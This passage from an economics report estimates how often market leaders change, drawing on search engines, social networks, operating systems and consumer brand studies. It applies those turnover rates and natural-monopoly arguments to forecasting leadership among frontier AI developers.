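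The same data allow a rough estimate of shares in the widest market. If removing YouTube raises Meta's share from 30 to 42 percent, YouTube must have about 29 percent, which leaves 41 percent for TikTok, Snapchat and MeWe together. Meta, YouTube or TikTok could be the leader. Even if TikTok had only half as much of users' time as Meta, the HHI would be above 1,800. The market would therefore still be highly concentrated by the American standard, although no firm is close to a monopoly.

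For governance, the company is usually the better unit to track, because companies make safety promises and obey laws. Counted by company, Facebook kept its lead throughout in the market the FTC proposed, and probably did even with TikTok included. A turnover rate for social networks should still be calculated twice, once assuming no change of leader after 2009 and once assuming one. TikTok also joined the leading group, whether or not it took first place.

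### The UK's 2017 study of platform markets

Before TikTok arrived, the British government published evidence that concentrated platform markets stay open to newcomers. *Dynamic Competition in Online Platforms* (2017), written by consultants for the UK's business department (BEIS), covers search engines, short-term accommodation, music, car insurance comparison sites and social networks. It draws on search trends, web traffic, interviews and a small survey. In most of these markets, new platforms had entered often and won substantial shares. Social networks were the most concentrated market with usable data, yet Instagram and Pinterest had recently entered successfully. Insurance comparison sites were less concentrated but had seen no important newcomer since about 2007. The consultants argued that network effects encourage firms to enter a market because they make it more valuable to whoever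 wins it.

TikTok's success a year later fits that finding well. But part of the earlier evidence was weaker than it looked, because BEIS counted Instagram separately from Facebook when it measured concentration. If Facebook had 70 percent of visits and Instagram 5, treating them as one company would add 2 × 70 × 5 = 700 points to the HHI. The study also lists the five most popular free US iPhone apps on one day in March 2016. Four were for social networking or messaging, and Facebook owned three of those.

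Google's long lead in search fits less well. A second federal judge has found that the company illegally monopolized advertising markets too, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals*. BEIS had little usable data on search and said it might be more stable than the other markets. It also warned that entry might become rarer as platform markets matured, and that much depended on how those markets were defined. The record since 2017 supports its claim that newcomers can grow large in concentrated markets, but they may do so without displacing the market leader.

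Its claim that platforms' market shares are "fragile" has held up worst. It rested partly on the survey, in which only 13 percent of Google's users said they would pay £5 a month for it. But Google and Facebook show users advertisements instead of charging them, and people seem to tolerate advertisements easily. When Facebook stopped showing advertisements to a small group of users, they spent only 7 percent more time on it.

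## Operating systems: Windows on the desktop, Android and iOS on phones

An operating system is the software that runs a computer's hardware and gives other programs basic functions, such as displaying text or saving files. Microsoft has led the market for personal computer operating systems since the 1980s, longer than Google has led search or Facebook has led social networking. No rival has beaten Windows on the desktop, but phones became a larger market than PCs, and Microsoft failed to win the phone market.

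### Who led and when

The PC industry began in 1975 and at first sold mostly to hobbyists. The Apple II and computers from various makers that ran the CP/M operating system soon pulled ahead. *Creative Destruction in the PC Industry* (Bresnahan, 2004) lists CP/M as the leading operating system of the 1970s, followed by MS-DOS in the 1980s and Windows from the 1990s. Microsoft owned both MS-DOS and Windows, so only the change from CP/M to MS-DOS put a new company in the lead.

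That change came between 1981, when IBM chose MS-DOS for its first PC, and 1986, when PCs built to IBM's design first passed half of the market, according to OSNews' *30 Years of Personal Computer Market Share Figures*. *Findings of Fact*, issued in 1999 by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in the antitrust case *United States v. Microsoft*, put Microsoft's share on computers with Intel-compatible chips above 90 percent in every year of the previous decade. With Apple's computers included, its share would still have been well above 80 percent.

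Windows fell below 90 percent of measured web use in November 2008, according to Fortune (2008). PupuWeb's *Is Windows 11 Taking Over Desktop PCs in February 2026* (2026) gives Windows 67 percent of desktop use in February, and Linuxiac's *Windows Drops Under 60% in Global Desktop OS Share* (2026) gives it 57 percent in June. Both figures come from StatCounter, a firm that tracks web traffic. People keep computers for years, so a real loss of ten points in four months is unlikely. StatCounter could not identify the operating system behind 17 percent of February's desktop traffic. Excluding that traffic raises the Windows share to about 80 percent, which suggests a slow decline since 2008.

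Phones had different leaders. Nokia, whose smartphones ran Symbian, dominated the phone market for the decade before Apple released the iPhone in 2007. Nokia outsold Samsung that year by more than two and a half to one. *Paradigm Shifts and the Winner's Curse*, a 2025 Stratechery essay by the industry analyst Ben Thompson, describes Symbian and BlackBerry's operating system as clearly obsolete by 2009. Apple's iOS and then Google's Android had a far better selection of apps. By the time Microsoft bought Nokia's phone business in 2014, Android and iOS split the world market. Android must have passed Symbian before then, most likely around 2011.

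| Market | Date | Leader | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCs | Late 1970s | CP/M | Bresnahan |
| PCs | By 1986 | MS-DOS | IBM-compatible PCs pass 50% (OSNews) |
| Intel-compatible PCs | 1989 to 1999 | MS-DOS, then Windows | Over 90% every year (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia) |
| Desktop web use | February 2026 | Windows | 67%, or 80% of identified use (PupuWeb) |
| Phones | To about 2009 | Symbian | Nokia's lead in phone sales (Stratechery) |
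| Phones and tablets | February 2026 | Android | About 68%, with iOS at 32%, ignoring other systems (PupuWeb) |

### The applications barrier to entry

Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson, who wrote the findings of fact, attributed Microsoft's hold on the PC mainly to what he called the applications barrier to entry. A program is expensive to write but almost free to copy, and its developer can't recover the money if it doesn't sell. Adapting the program to run on another operating system takes more time and money. Developers therefore write first, and often only, for the system with the most users.

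Buyers want a system that runs the programs they need now, those they may want later, and new versions of both. The safest choice is the system with the most programs, which is the one that already has the most users.

If adapting a program for another operating system costs $1 million, each copy earns $20, and one user in a hundred buys it, the developer profits only if the system has more than 5 million users. BeOS, a small rival to Windows that handled video and sound well, had about 750,000. A new system might reach 5 million if hundreds of developers adapted their programs at once, but each would rather wait for the others.

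Jackson found one incentive that works against the barrier. The first word processor on a new operating system has no competition there, so its developer may take the risk. But once every major category has one program, later developers lose that incentive, and the system may stall with few programs and a small market share.

IBM tried to overcome the barrier in late 1994 with an operating system called OS/2 Warp. It spent tens of millions of dollars trying to attract developers and to copy enough of Windows for Windows programs to run on OS/2. The copying failed partly because Microsoft kept adding functions to Windows. OS/2 peaked at about 2,500 programs and 10 percent of the market, while Windows had more than 70,000 programs. IBM stopped trying to attract developers in 1996. Apple had more than 12,000 programs and still could not attract many Windows users.

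The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to the court's use of the 70,000-program figure. The figure probably overstates how many programs a rival would have needed, since nobody uses more than a tiny fraction of them. The failure of IBM's OS/2 is better evidence, because IBM had plenty of money and a famous name.

Microsoft was able to replace its own products despite the barrier because new versions of Windows ran programs written for old ones. This is why Windows could replace MS-DOS while Microsoft remained the supplier.

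### How new users weaken an old barrier

CP/M lost despite having a similar barrier on a smaller scale. Bresnahan traces its fall to two programs that its makers did not write. VisiCalc, a spreadsheet for the Apple II, and WordStar, a word processor for CP/M machines, made PCs useful to office workers. Companies, which already trusted IBM, then began buying PCs.

The new buyers greatly outnumbered the hobbyists and had little reason to care what hobbyists used. If ten newcomers arrive for every existing user, the existing users make up only an eleventh of the eventual market, and newcomers can base their choice on what other newcomers choose. IBM also made switching easy, because MS-DOS was close enough to CP/M that developers could quickly adapt their existing programs. CP/M's makers were working on a more radical improvement, which arrived too late. Apple released a business computer before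 IBM did, but it kept breaking down.

Bresnahan also explains why these upheavals stopped in the early 1990s. Until then, independent companies sold the most popular programs, and they gained from competition among the makers of the computers and operating systems their programs ran on. Lotus, which made the leading spreadsheet of the 1980s, helped the makers of IBM-compatible PCs compete with IBM. After Windows 3.0 brought another wave of new users, Microsoft's Word and Excel replaced the leading word processor and spreadsheet. After that, no other company sold a program popular enough to help a rival operating system get started.

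Netscape's web browser threatened Windows' dominance. It attracted millions of home users and ran on every kind of PC, so programs written for it could have made the choice of operating system less important. Microsoft assigned thousands of people to build a competing browser. It also blocked PC makers and internet providers from distributing Netscape's, which broke antitrust law. Bresnahan, who worked for the Justice Department's antitrust division during the trial, says nobody can know whether Windows would otherwise have lost its dominance.

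His account is relevant to any forecast that AI leadership will stabilize as the industry matures. He rejects the idea that PC leadership stabilized simply because the market matured, since outsiders were still inventing important products when the leader stopped changing. He argues that it stabilized because one company had come to control both the operating system and the most important programs.

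### Eclipsed but not displaced

Jackson concluded that phones and other small devices would not threaten Windows for the foreseeable future, because he expected most buyers to use them alongside a PC. He was right on that narrow point for years. PC sales reached 353 million in 2011, then a record, according to Infostory's *35 years of Personal Computing* (2012).

But phones were growing much faster. *'Post-PC Era' Predicted By Steve Jobs Taking Hold as Samsung Tops Apple* (2013) gives estimates from the research firm IDC for sales of PCs, tablets and smartphones combined. PCs fell from 52 percent of the total in 2010 to 29 percent in 2012, while smartphones rose from 45 to 60 percent. Phones probably became the larger market in 2011, the same year PC sales set their record.

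AppleInsider's *In five years, Microsoft's share of personal computing fell* describes a steeper drop, from about 90 percent of computing devices in 2008 to under a third five years later. The 2008 figure is probably too high. PCs of every kind made up only about half of IDC's total in 2010, so it must leave out many of the Symbian and BlackBerry phones then on sale. Web use changed more slowly than sales. TechSpot reported in April 2017 that Android had overtaken Windows as the most used operating system, up from 2.4 percent five years earlier. In February 2026 Android was still only modestly ahead across all devices, with 36 percent to 31 percent for Windows and 17 percent for iOS.

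Barwise, a marketing professor who wrote a book chapter on the subject with Leo Watkins, argues that this is what normally happens to leading technology companies. New markets are very competitive, but once a company has a clear lead it is almost impossible to displace. The danger is that a larger market develops alongside the first and another company dominates it. Barwise borrows Thompson's phrase for companies in this position, "eclipsed but not displaced". IBM still leads in mainframes, the large computers that banks and governments use, and Microsoft still leads on PCs.

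The pattern fits Microsoft and IBM well, but it fits MySpace and Nokia less well. MySpace had three times Facebook's American audience in 2007 and lost directly to Facebook less than two years later. Nokia led phones for a decade, but its smartphone business did not survive the iPhone and Android, whereas IBM's mainframes survived the PC. Defending the pattern by saying that MySpace's lead was never clear, or that touchscreen phones were a new market, depends on knowing the outcome. In 2005, a forecaster with only Barwise's rule could not have told that Nokia's lead was less secure than Microsoft's.

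### Why Microsoft lost phones

Microsoft released Windows Mobile in 2000, seven years before the iPhone. Google bought Android because it feared that Microsoft would dominate phones as it had PCs.

*Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) uses IBM's move into PCs and Microsoft's response to the internet to offer an alternative to the common explanation that large companies fail in new markets because they grow complacent. Both companies were well run, saw the new market soon enough and invested heavily. IBM's PC business reached $4 billion and would have been the world's third-largest computer company if it had been separate. Microsoft's internet group grew to more than 4,000 people. Both companies eventually folded the new business back into the old one and stopped competing seriously for the new market.

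They attribute the difficulty to assets that belong to the whole company and cannot be divided, most clearly its reputation. Suppose customers in the old market want reliability and customers in the new one want speed and openness. A startup can build a reputation for speed from scratch, but an incumbent has one name for both businesses, so whatever it does in one market affects its reputation in the other. Managers of the two businesses then fight over how to use the name, and a separate division doesn't help because it still carries that name. The old business usually has the stronger claim, since it built the reputation and earns most of the money.

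Their study does not cover phones, but one episode in Stratechery's account fits it. Microsoft's Office programs would have benefited from running on iPhones as early as possible, but Steve Ballmer, then chief executive, held back the iPhone version until a touchscreen version for Windows was ready. Two parts of the company wanted to use the same asset, Office, in opposite ways, and Ballmer sided with the older part.

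Thompson puts more weight on pride. Windows offered little advantage on phones, which had touchscreens and different chips, but Microsoft kept treating it as an advantage. Nokia could have adopted Android and relied on its own superb factories and distribution. Samsung did roughly that and thrived, which shows that an established phone maker could survive the change. Bresnahan and his coauthors warn against judging managers by results, and Samsung's success was harder to predict in 2007 than it seems now. Samsung also had no popular operating system of its own to protect, so its success is consistent with both explanations.

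### Why phones settled on two systems

Android and iOS have been the two leading phone operating systems for more than a decade. In StatCounter's February 2026 figures, the split in use between them gives an HHI of about 5,600, far above the US threshold for high concentration, but neither Google nor Apple has a monopoly on phone operating systems.

The applications barrier helps explain why there are two phone systems. It protects the larger system only while the smaller one has too few users to repay the cost of adapting a program. That threshold was 5 million users in the earlier example. Android and iOS are both far beyond any plausible threshold, so developers write for both. The maker of a third system has to persuade developers to adapt their programs again for a much smaller audience, which neither BlackBerry nor Microsoft managed to do.

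Apple and Google also have less reason to try to drive each other out of the market than two similar companies would. Apple sells its own phones and, according to Stratechery, earned almost all of the industry's profits from a bit under half of the industry's unit sales. Google lets other manufacturers use Android and makes its money from search, including searches on iPhones, where it pays Apple to be the default search engine. Google leads in users and Apple in profit, and both rankings have been stable. A forecast for AI should therefore allow for two or three lasting leaders, as well as for a monopoly or constant turnover.

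### Whether digital leads now last longer

Business school professors Joost Rietveld and Melissa Schilling argue that digital platforms keep their leads longer than earlier technology products did. NYU Stern's *Why Big Tech Stays on Top* summarizes their reasons. Software now updates itself over the internet, so users never have to choose between a new version and a competitor. Companies use their users' data to improve the product. Users also build up playlists, settings and other personal features that they would lose by leaving. Each of these effects strengthens the others.

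The point about updates is the most persuasive. Lotus and WordPerfect lost their markets when customers were moving to Windows and had to buy new software anyway. The search experiment, in which about a third of users were persistently inattentive, also suggests that people rarely reconsider a product that keeps working. But Microsoft's lead began when software came on disks, and it has lasted longer than Google's or Facebook's, so long leads do not depend on automatic updates. Personalization can also help a newcomer, as it did TikTok. None of these mechanisms would keep a company ahead if its customers moved to a new kind of product where its data and updates were little use.

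### What a comparable shift in AI would look like

Thompson asks whether AI could weaken Apple and Amazon as phones weakened Microsoft. Both companies expect AI models to become interchangeable, like computer memory, and plan to supply them through the phones and data centers they already run. They could be wrong if the main use of AI becomes agents that do whole jobs without supervision, because customers would then pay for the best model instead of the cheapest. Another possible threat to the two companies is glasses on which AI generates whatever display the wearer needs at that moment.

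For AI developers, the move from chatbots to agents looks less disruptive than the move from PCs to phones. Windows programs did not run on iPhones, but the same model can answer a question in a chat window and work as an agent for hours. A developer that leads in chatbots can therefore keep most of its strengths when it enters the market for agents, though agents may create their own forms of lock-in.

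A closer parallel would be a change that made huge data centers much less valuable. One possibility, suggested by Stratechery's description of Apple's plan, is small models that run on the phone, can use the owner's private data and are good enough for most purposes. If that worked, Apple could end up with most of the users while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still built the most capable models. A new training method that needed far less computing power would be more disruptive, because it could let unfamiliar companies build the most capable models too.

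These two shifts would have very different consequences for safety. Small models on phones might take most of the revenue from today's leaders without changing who could build the most dangerous systems, so existing safety commitments would still cover the right firms. Cheap training could change who could build them, and could do so within months. A ranking of chatbots by number of users might not show either shift at first. In 2012, Windows would still have ranked far ahead among PC operating systems, even though smartphones outsold PCs by two to one that year.

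## Turning past markets into rates of turnover

Search engines, social networks and operating systems all changed leaders fairly often when they were young and rarely afterwards. A forecast needs that pattern in numbers. The simplest number to use is the turnover rate, h:

h = changes of leader / years in which a change could have happened

If the rate stays constant, the chance that a leader keeps first place for t years is

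P(t) = exp(−ht)

At a rate h of 0.1 a year, or one change every ten years on average, a leader has a 90 percent chance of lasting one year and a 61 percent chance of lasting five. Half of such leaders lose their position within 0.693/h years, which here is about seven. By the same formula, if half the leaders in a study lost their position within 20 years, the rate was about 0.035 a year. Converting results to rates lets us compare studies that report them in different forms.

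### Counting changes in the four markets

The table splits each market's history into an early phase, which ends at the last clear change of leader, and a settled phase, which runs from then until 2026. The table ranks companies rather than products, so Microsoft's replacement of MS-DOS with Windows doesn't count as a change.

| Market | Early phase | Changes | Settled phase | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
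| Search engines | 1994–2003 (9 years) | 1 (Yahoo to Google) | 2003–2026 (23 years) | 0 |
| Social networks | 2002–2009 (7 years) | 2 (Friendster to MySpace to Facebook) | 2009–2026 (17 years) | 0, or 1 with TikTok |
| PC operating systems | 1975–1984 (9 years) | 1 (CP/M to MS-DOS) | 1984–2026 (42 years) | 0 |
| Phone operating systems | 2000–2011 (11 years) | 1 (Symbian to Android) | 2011–2026 (15 years) | 0 |
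| Total | 36 years | 5 | 97 years | 0 or 1 |

Some of these dates, such as 2003 for Google and 1984 for MS-DOS, are guesses within a range of several years. The phone market starts in 2000 because the first Symbian phone, the Ericsson R380, came out that year. SixDegrees is missing because it closed two years before Friendster opened, so no rival overtook it.

Five changes of leader in 36 years give an early-phase rate of 0.14 changes per year. At that rate, a leader has a 50 percent chance of lasting five years. There was quite possibly one more change among the search engines of the 1990s, and counting it would reduce that chance to 43 percent. Also starting the phone market in 2007, with the iPhone, would reduce it further, to 36 percent.

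The settled phase had no changes in 97 years, which gives a rate of zero and implies that today's leaders will last forever. A common fix is to add half a change to the count. The rate is then 0.005 a year, and the chance of lasting five years is 97 percent. If TikTok has overtaken Facebook, the rate is 0.015 and the chance is 93 percent.

The figure of half a change is only a convention, so we can also calculate how high the true rate could be before a record with no changes became surprising. At a rate of 0.031 changes a year, the chance of seeing no change in 97 years is exp(−0.031 × 97), or 5 percent. The record is therefore just about compatible with a five-year chance of no change as low as 86 percent. For the early phase, which had five changes, a 95 percent confidence interval for the same five-year chance runs from 20 to 80 percent.

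### Drawing the line with hindsight

The calculation uses small numbers, but a worse problem is that each settled phase begins after the last clear change of leader, so it can't contain one. Even a market where the lead changed hands at random would look stable after its last change. A forecaster in 2006 would not have known that Google would lead search for the next twenty years, or that Nokia was about to lose its lead in phones.

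A fairer rule would use only what people could have known at the time. Suppose a market counts as settled once the same company has led it for five years, and becomes unsettled again when that company loses the lead. Under this rule, Symbian's market was settled from 2005, so Symbian's fall in 2011 was a change in a settled market. CP/M and Yahoo may also have led for more than five years before they fell, but the evidence on their early years is too thin to be sure. MySpace probably led for slightly less than five years.

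| Rule for calling a market settled | Five-year chance if unsettled | Five-year chance if settled |
|---|---|---|
| The last change has already happened | 50% | 97% |
| Five years in first place, and only Symbian fell after reaching it | 67% | 94% |
| The same, but CP/M and Yahoo had each led for seven years when they fell | 80% | 84% |

The gap between the phases shrinks from 47 points to 27, and then to 4. So whether a forecaster could have used the phases at the time depends on when CP/M and Yahoo took the lead, and nobody recorded those dates well.

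### The trouble with famous markets

Search, social networks and operating systems come to mind because a giant dominates each of them, which biases the sample toward long leads. Research on consumer brands shows how large this bias can be. In 1983 the trade magazine Advertising Age looked at 25 brands that had led their product categories in 1923, among them Coca-Cola, Gillette and Campbell's soup. The magazine's list shows 19 still in first place, according to *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993), though *The Formation of Consumer Brand Preferences* (Bronnenberg and Dubé, 2016) counts 20 as still dominant. If 19 of 25 leaders survive 60 years, the turnover rate is 0.0046 per year, almost exactly the rate calculated above for settled markets.

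The marketing researcher Peter Golder later re-examined all 100 categories in the 1923 data. Bronnenberg and Dubé report that only 23 percent of the leaders he studied were still first in 1997. That is a turnover rate of 0.020 a year, more than four times the rate from the magazine's list, which consisted mostly of food brands. Food brands keep their leads unusually well.

Failed companies also tend to drop out of the data. To avoid this, Golder and Tellis used newspapers, trade magazines and books, many written while the markets were developing, to identify the first company to sell in each of 36 categories. Almost half of these pioneers had failed, and the average market share of the whole group was 10 percent. Earlier studies, which relied on reports from surviving companies, had put the average at about 30 percent. Some successful firms had probably come to believe, wrongly, they were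 first.

In the same study, the real pioneer still led in two of seven categories picked because they had a well-known pioneer, but in only one of 17 recent consumer categories picked without regard to fame. These samples are small, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if choosing famous cases exaggerates how often pioneers keep their lead.

The four technology markets aren't independent of one another either. Google leads search and owns Android, so an event that seriously weakened it could change the leader in two of the four markets at once.

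Microsoft's lead in PCs supplies 42 of the 97 settled years. Without it, the estimated chance that a leader keeps its lead for five years falls only from 97 to 96 percent, but the lowest chance compatible with the record falls from 86 to 76 percent. Even the 76 percent figure treats each year as independent evidence. The same barrier protected Windows in 1995 and 1996, so the second year added little evidence about how often such barriers fail.

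### What larger samples show

*Long-Term Market Leadership Persistence* (Golder, Irwin and Mitra, 2013) provides the broadest evidence on first place, covering the leading brands in 125 consumer product categories at seven dates from 1921 to 2010. The time it took for half the leaders to lose first place ranged from 12 to 52 years, depending on the era and the type of product. Those periods imply turnover rates of 0.058 to 0.013 per year, or a 75 to 94 percent chance that a leader keeps first place for five years. Leadership was more stable than average in food and household supplies, and less stable in clothing and durable goods.

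Golder's earlier work with the same coauthors covered 1921 to 2005. According to Tuck School of Business' *Don't Cry for Coca-Cola*, more than 95 percent of leading brands kept first place from one year to the next, yet half lost it over a couple of decades. These findings are consistent, because if 96.6 percent of leaders keep first place each year, half lose it within 20 years. At that rate, about one in six loses it within five years.

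*Market Share Dynamics and the 'Persistence of Leadership' Debate* (Sutton, 2004) studied 45 narrowly defined Japanese manufacturing industries, from beer and margarine to photocopiers, over 23 years. Japan had unusually good data, and mergers were so rare that a change of leader nearly always meant one firm had outsold another. In the 15 years after the study's fifth year, the runner-up overtook the leader in 11 of the 45 industries. *The persistence of market leadership* (Kato and Honjo, 2009) found that Japanese manufacturing leaders kept first place for 20 years on average from 1975.

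| Sample | Finding | Rate | Five-year chance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 chosen brands, 1923–1983 | 76% still first | 0.005 | 98% | Golder and Tellis |
| 100 categories, 1923–1997 | 23% still first | 0.020 | 91% | Bronnenberg and Dubé |
| 125 categories, 1921–2010 | Half fell within 12 to 52 years | 0.013–0.058 | 75–94% | Golder, Irwin and Mitra |
| 45 Japanese industries | Runner-up overtook 11 leaders in 15 years | 0.019 | 91% | Sutton |
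| Japanese manufacturing, 1975–2004 | Leaders lasted 20 years on average | 0.050 | 78% | Kato and Honjo |

The rates are approximate because each assumes constant turnover. Sutton's rate is a little low because it leaves out leaders that were overtaken by a firm other than the runner-up. The rate for Kato and Honjo may be too high, since their data stop in 2004, when some leaders were still in place. Brand studies also count some changes that would not matter for governance because the same company owned both brands. For example, Procter & Gamble owned both Dreft, the first laundry detergent in Golder and Tellis's data, and Tide, the later leader.

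Every sample except the 25 chosen brands gives a five-year chance between 75 and 94 percent, well above the 50 percent calculated for the early phase and below the 97 percent for the settled phase. The two-phase model would predict a figure in between, because an average over many industries mixes young markets with old ones. But such a figure would also be expected if the true difference between the phases were much smaller than the four famous markets suggest.

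No firm that first appeared in Sutton's data on Japanese industries during the period overtook a leader, so every new leader was already an established supplier. Google and Facebook, by contrast, both entered after the companies they displaced. New leaders may therefore be outsiders more often in young technology markets than in manufacturing, although four markets are too few to establish this.

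### What counts as losing the lead

Measured turnover rates also depend on how often someone checks who leads. Golder, Irwin and Mitra's second dataset recorded the leaders of 883 product categories every quarter from 2003 to 2008. According to strategy+business' *The Battle to Retain Market Leadership*, 1,004 companies lost first place and regained it within three quarters, and another 223 regained it later. The average category therefore had at least one loss of the lead about every four years, a higher rate than in the early phase of the technology markets. Someone who checked every five years would miss most of these changes.

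Changes that lasted longer were usually permanent. *For Fallen Brand Leaders, an Uphill Climb*, from the Tuck School of Business, reports that 330 of 500 leaders kept first place across the longer intervals between the seven dates. Former leaders regained the lead in only 18 cases. The school gives this as 4 percent of all 500, but a leader could return only after losing the lead, so the better figure is 11 percent of the 170 changes.

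A sensible rule is to count a change of leader only once the new leader has stayed ahead for about a year. Otherwise, two companies with nearly equal shares could produce a high turnover rate just by trading places every few months. All five changes in the first table meet this standard.

Turnover also varies by period. Golder, Irwin and Mitra found that leaders were much less secure in recent eras than in earlier ones. Bessen, Denk and colleagues (2021), in *Declining Industrial Disruption*, found that since 2000, US firms in the top four of their industry have become less likely to have dropped out of it four years later. They attribute most of the change to leading firms' heavy investment in their own software. According to Michel's summary of their full paper, displacement had been rising until 2000.

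These findings don't necessarily conflict, because one study tracks first place among consumer brands and the other membership of a leading group of firms. Golder, Irwin and Mitra also added nearly 50 categories of technology products that had emerged in recent decades, so some of the extra turnover may reflect the youth of those markets rather than the era.

### Do leads become safer with time?

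Golder and Tellis provide the best evidence that they do. In the 16 categories that began after the Second World War, pioneers typically led for only five years. That implies a rate of 0.14, the same as in the early phase of the four technology markets. The firms that led once sales began to grow quickly did much better, and were still first in 44 percent of those categories at the time of the study. Golder and Tellis attribute this to the large sums these firms were willing to commit.

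The pioneers' leads also varied more in length than they would at a constant rate of turnover. The median lead was five years, which at a constant rate would mean an average of about seven, but the actual average was twelve because a few leads lasted far longer than the rest. Either leads became safer the longer they lasted, or some pioneers were much stronger from the start and the weaker ones lost their leads first.

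Sutton's data suggest that much of this may be sorting. Of his 11 changes, 9 came in the first five years and only 2 in the next ten, so the implied rate falls from about 0.045 to 0.006. Markets settling down over time may not explain this fall, because many of these industries were mature and the fifth year of the data was not a turning point in their history.

Sutton compared this with a benchmark in which the leader and the runner-up are equally capable and only luck moves their market shares. Leads can last surprisingly long under those conditions, just as one player may stay ahead for most of a long coin-tossing game. A long lead is therefore weak evidence that anything protects the leader.

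He found that the typical size of a firm's yearly change in share rises with the square root of the share. This lets him measure the gap between the top two firms as

g = (√m₁ − √m₂) / (σ√2)

where m₁ and m₂ are their market shares and σ measures how volatile shares are in that industry. Under pure luck, the typical time until the runner-up catches up grows with the square of g. If the shares are 36 and 25 percent, the difference between the square roots is 1. For Google and Bing in 2020, with about 90 and 6 percent, it is 7, so catching up would take about fifty times as long in an equally volatile market. This is only an illustration, because one firm's gain is usually the other's loss in a market that concentrated, and Sutton's formula assumes that the two move independently.

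The benchmark predicted about 8 changes in the first five years and 6 or 7 in the next ten. Luck alone makes the rate fall by about half, because leaders who are barely ahead are overtaken quickly and those who remain have larger leads. The actual rate fell by much more. There were 11 changes in total, fewer than the 15 predicted but within the benchmark's margin of error. A second test, which did not rely on estimates of volatility, also found that firms that had pulled ahead were harder to catch than luck alone would explain.

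Sutton warns against looking for one general cause. New products appeared rapidly in both cash registers and margarine, yet cash register makers kept overtaking one another while margarine makers' shares barely moved, because rivals quickly copied every successful product. He found nothing observable in 1974 that would have predicted which industries' shares would settle, and he thinks choosing different industries could have changed his overall result.

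The most robust result is that an estimate of turnover depends mainly on which phase a market is in. Counting TikTok as a change moves the five-year chance by 4 points, while moving from the settled rate to the early one lowers it by 47. If p is the probability that a market is still in its early phase, the leader's chance of lasting five years is

P(5) = 0.50p + 0.97(1 − p)

Each ten-point increase in p lowers the result by almost five points. With the rates from the five-year rule, under which only Symbian fell from a settled lead, it lowers the result by just under three. The size and age of the lead both help estimate p, but neither is enough alone. Symbian lost a large lead that it had held for years.

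## How the economics of frontier AI differ from those markets

Past turnover rates are a fair guide to frontier AI only where the same forces apply. Some forces that kept Google, Facebook and Microsoft in first place are weaker in AI, and AI also has a few new forces. A force can also affect the leader and the leading group differently. High training costs keep newcomers out of the leading group, but they don't protect the leader from rivals that can also afford them.

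### Natural monopoly and the cost of training

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two could. Where C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, the condition is

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and each answer costs one cent. One developer can supply 100 billion answers for $2 billion, while two developers that each train a model would need $3 billion to supply the same total.

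Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, applied this reasoning to the models behind chatbots and concluded that the most capable ones tend toward natural monopoly. OpenAI had spent over $100 million training GPT-4 before selling any access to it, but each reply cost little to produce. The same model could plan a holiday or check computer code, so its developer could spread the training cost over many industries. The leaders had also secured scarce chips, researchers and private data, and had stopped publishing how their best models worked. Vipra and Korinek thought network effects were minor, however, and didn't expect being first to be enough, because a leader would have to keep spending heavily on products, marketing and distribution. They expected intense competition behind the frontier, where less advanced chips and less specialized engineers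 are good enough.

Windows also had high fixed costs, but Microsoft could earn money for years from work it had already paid for. A frontier developer has to pay again, and pay more, for every generation of models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020. These repeated, rising costs make the leading group harder to join than in the older markets, but they also make the lead less secure, because a developer can lose first place after one disappointing generation.

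*Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, a 2024 paper by Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk of RAND, an American research organization, proposes a test for natural monopoly based on five criteria: economies of scale, economies of scope (savings from using one model for many products), sunk costs, network effects, and how alike the competing products are. Frontier AI in 2026 clearly meets the criteria for scope and sunk costs, since developers cannot recover the money spent on a failed training run. It meets the network effects criterion poorly, and its products are similar but not identical.

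Economies of scale are less clear than they were in 2024, when RAND treated the cost of running models as less significant than the cost of training them. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, suggest that OpenAI spends perhaps $5 billion answering its users' questions, compared with about $1 billion to train GPT-5. In the example above, the average answer costs 2 cents when the developer sells 100 billion of them and 1.1 cents when it sells a trillion. Beyond a trillion, unlimited growth would save only another tenth of a cent per answer. One firm serving the whole market would still have the lowest costs, but a smaller rival's disadvantage would be slight.

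### From natural monopoly to a risk of tipping

When Korinek and Vipra wrote their first version, GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. By November 2024, their *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) counted 16 developers whose models had surpassed the original GPT-4. In blind comparisons by users, OpenAI's best model beat Anthropic's, which ranked fourth, only 58 percent of the time. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92 percent in under 20 months, and many observers thought that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

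Korinek and Vipra now called the competition fierce, but they did not think it would necessarily last. Digital platforms had also gone through years of rapid entry and heavy losses, until most firms gave up and the survivors could charge monopoly prices. Economists call this tipping. Korinek and Vipra attributed it to economies of scale and scope, network effects, feedback from user data, and users' inertia. They found that economies of scale and scope were as strong in AI as in the older platforms, while network effects were much weaker. User data was helpful but not the main source of better models, and inertia was still important. They added that a developer with better models can use them to build the next ones faster, an advantage the platforms never had.

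The evidence on how long a technical lead lasts changed between the two versions, but the argument about costs barely did. The 2023 paper also made a weaker prediction, that a small number of firms would produce the best models while many others competed behind them. This still describes the market at the end of 2026.

Korinek and Vipra point out that rising training costs quickly reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. But the market is growing too, and they could not tell whether training costs or the market would grow faster.

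### How many developers the market can pay for

*The Reverse Big Push* (2026) gives a simple condition for entry: a developer trains a model only if the profit it expects on each use, added up over the model's lifetime, covers the cost of training. The same idea gives a rough limit on the number of developers. Suppose N equal developers share annual revenue R, keep a fraction m of it after paying to run their models, and must each spend F a year to stay at the frontier. Then

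mR / N ≥ F, so N ≤ mR / F

You and Bye put the industry's revenue at around $175 billion a year in June 2026. Goldstein and Salib's figures for OpenAI in 2025, about $13 billion in revenue and $5 billion in running costs, imply that m, the share of revenue left after running costs, is about 0.6. At that margin, the industry would have roughly $105 billion a year to pay for development.

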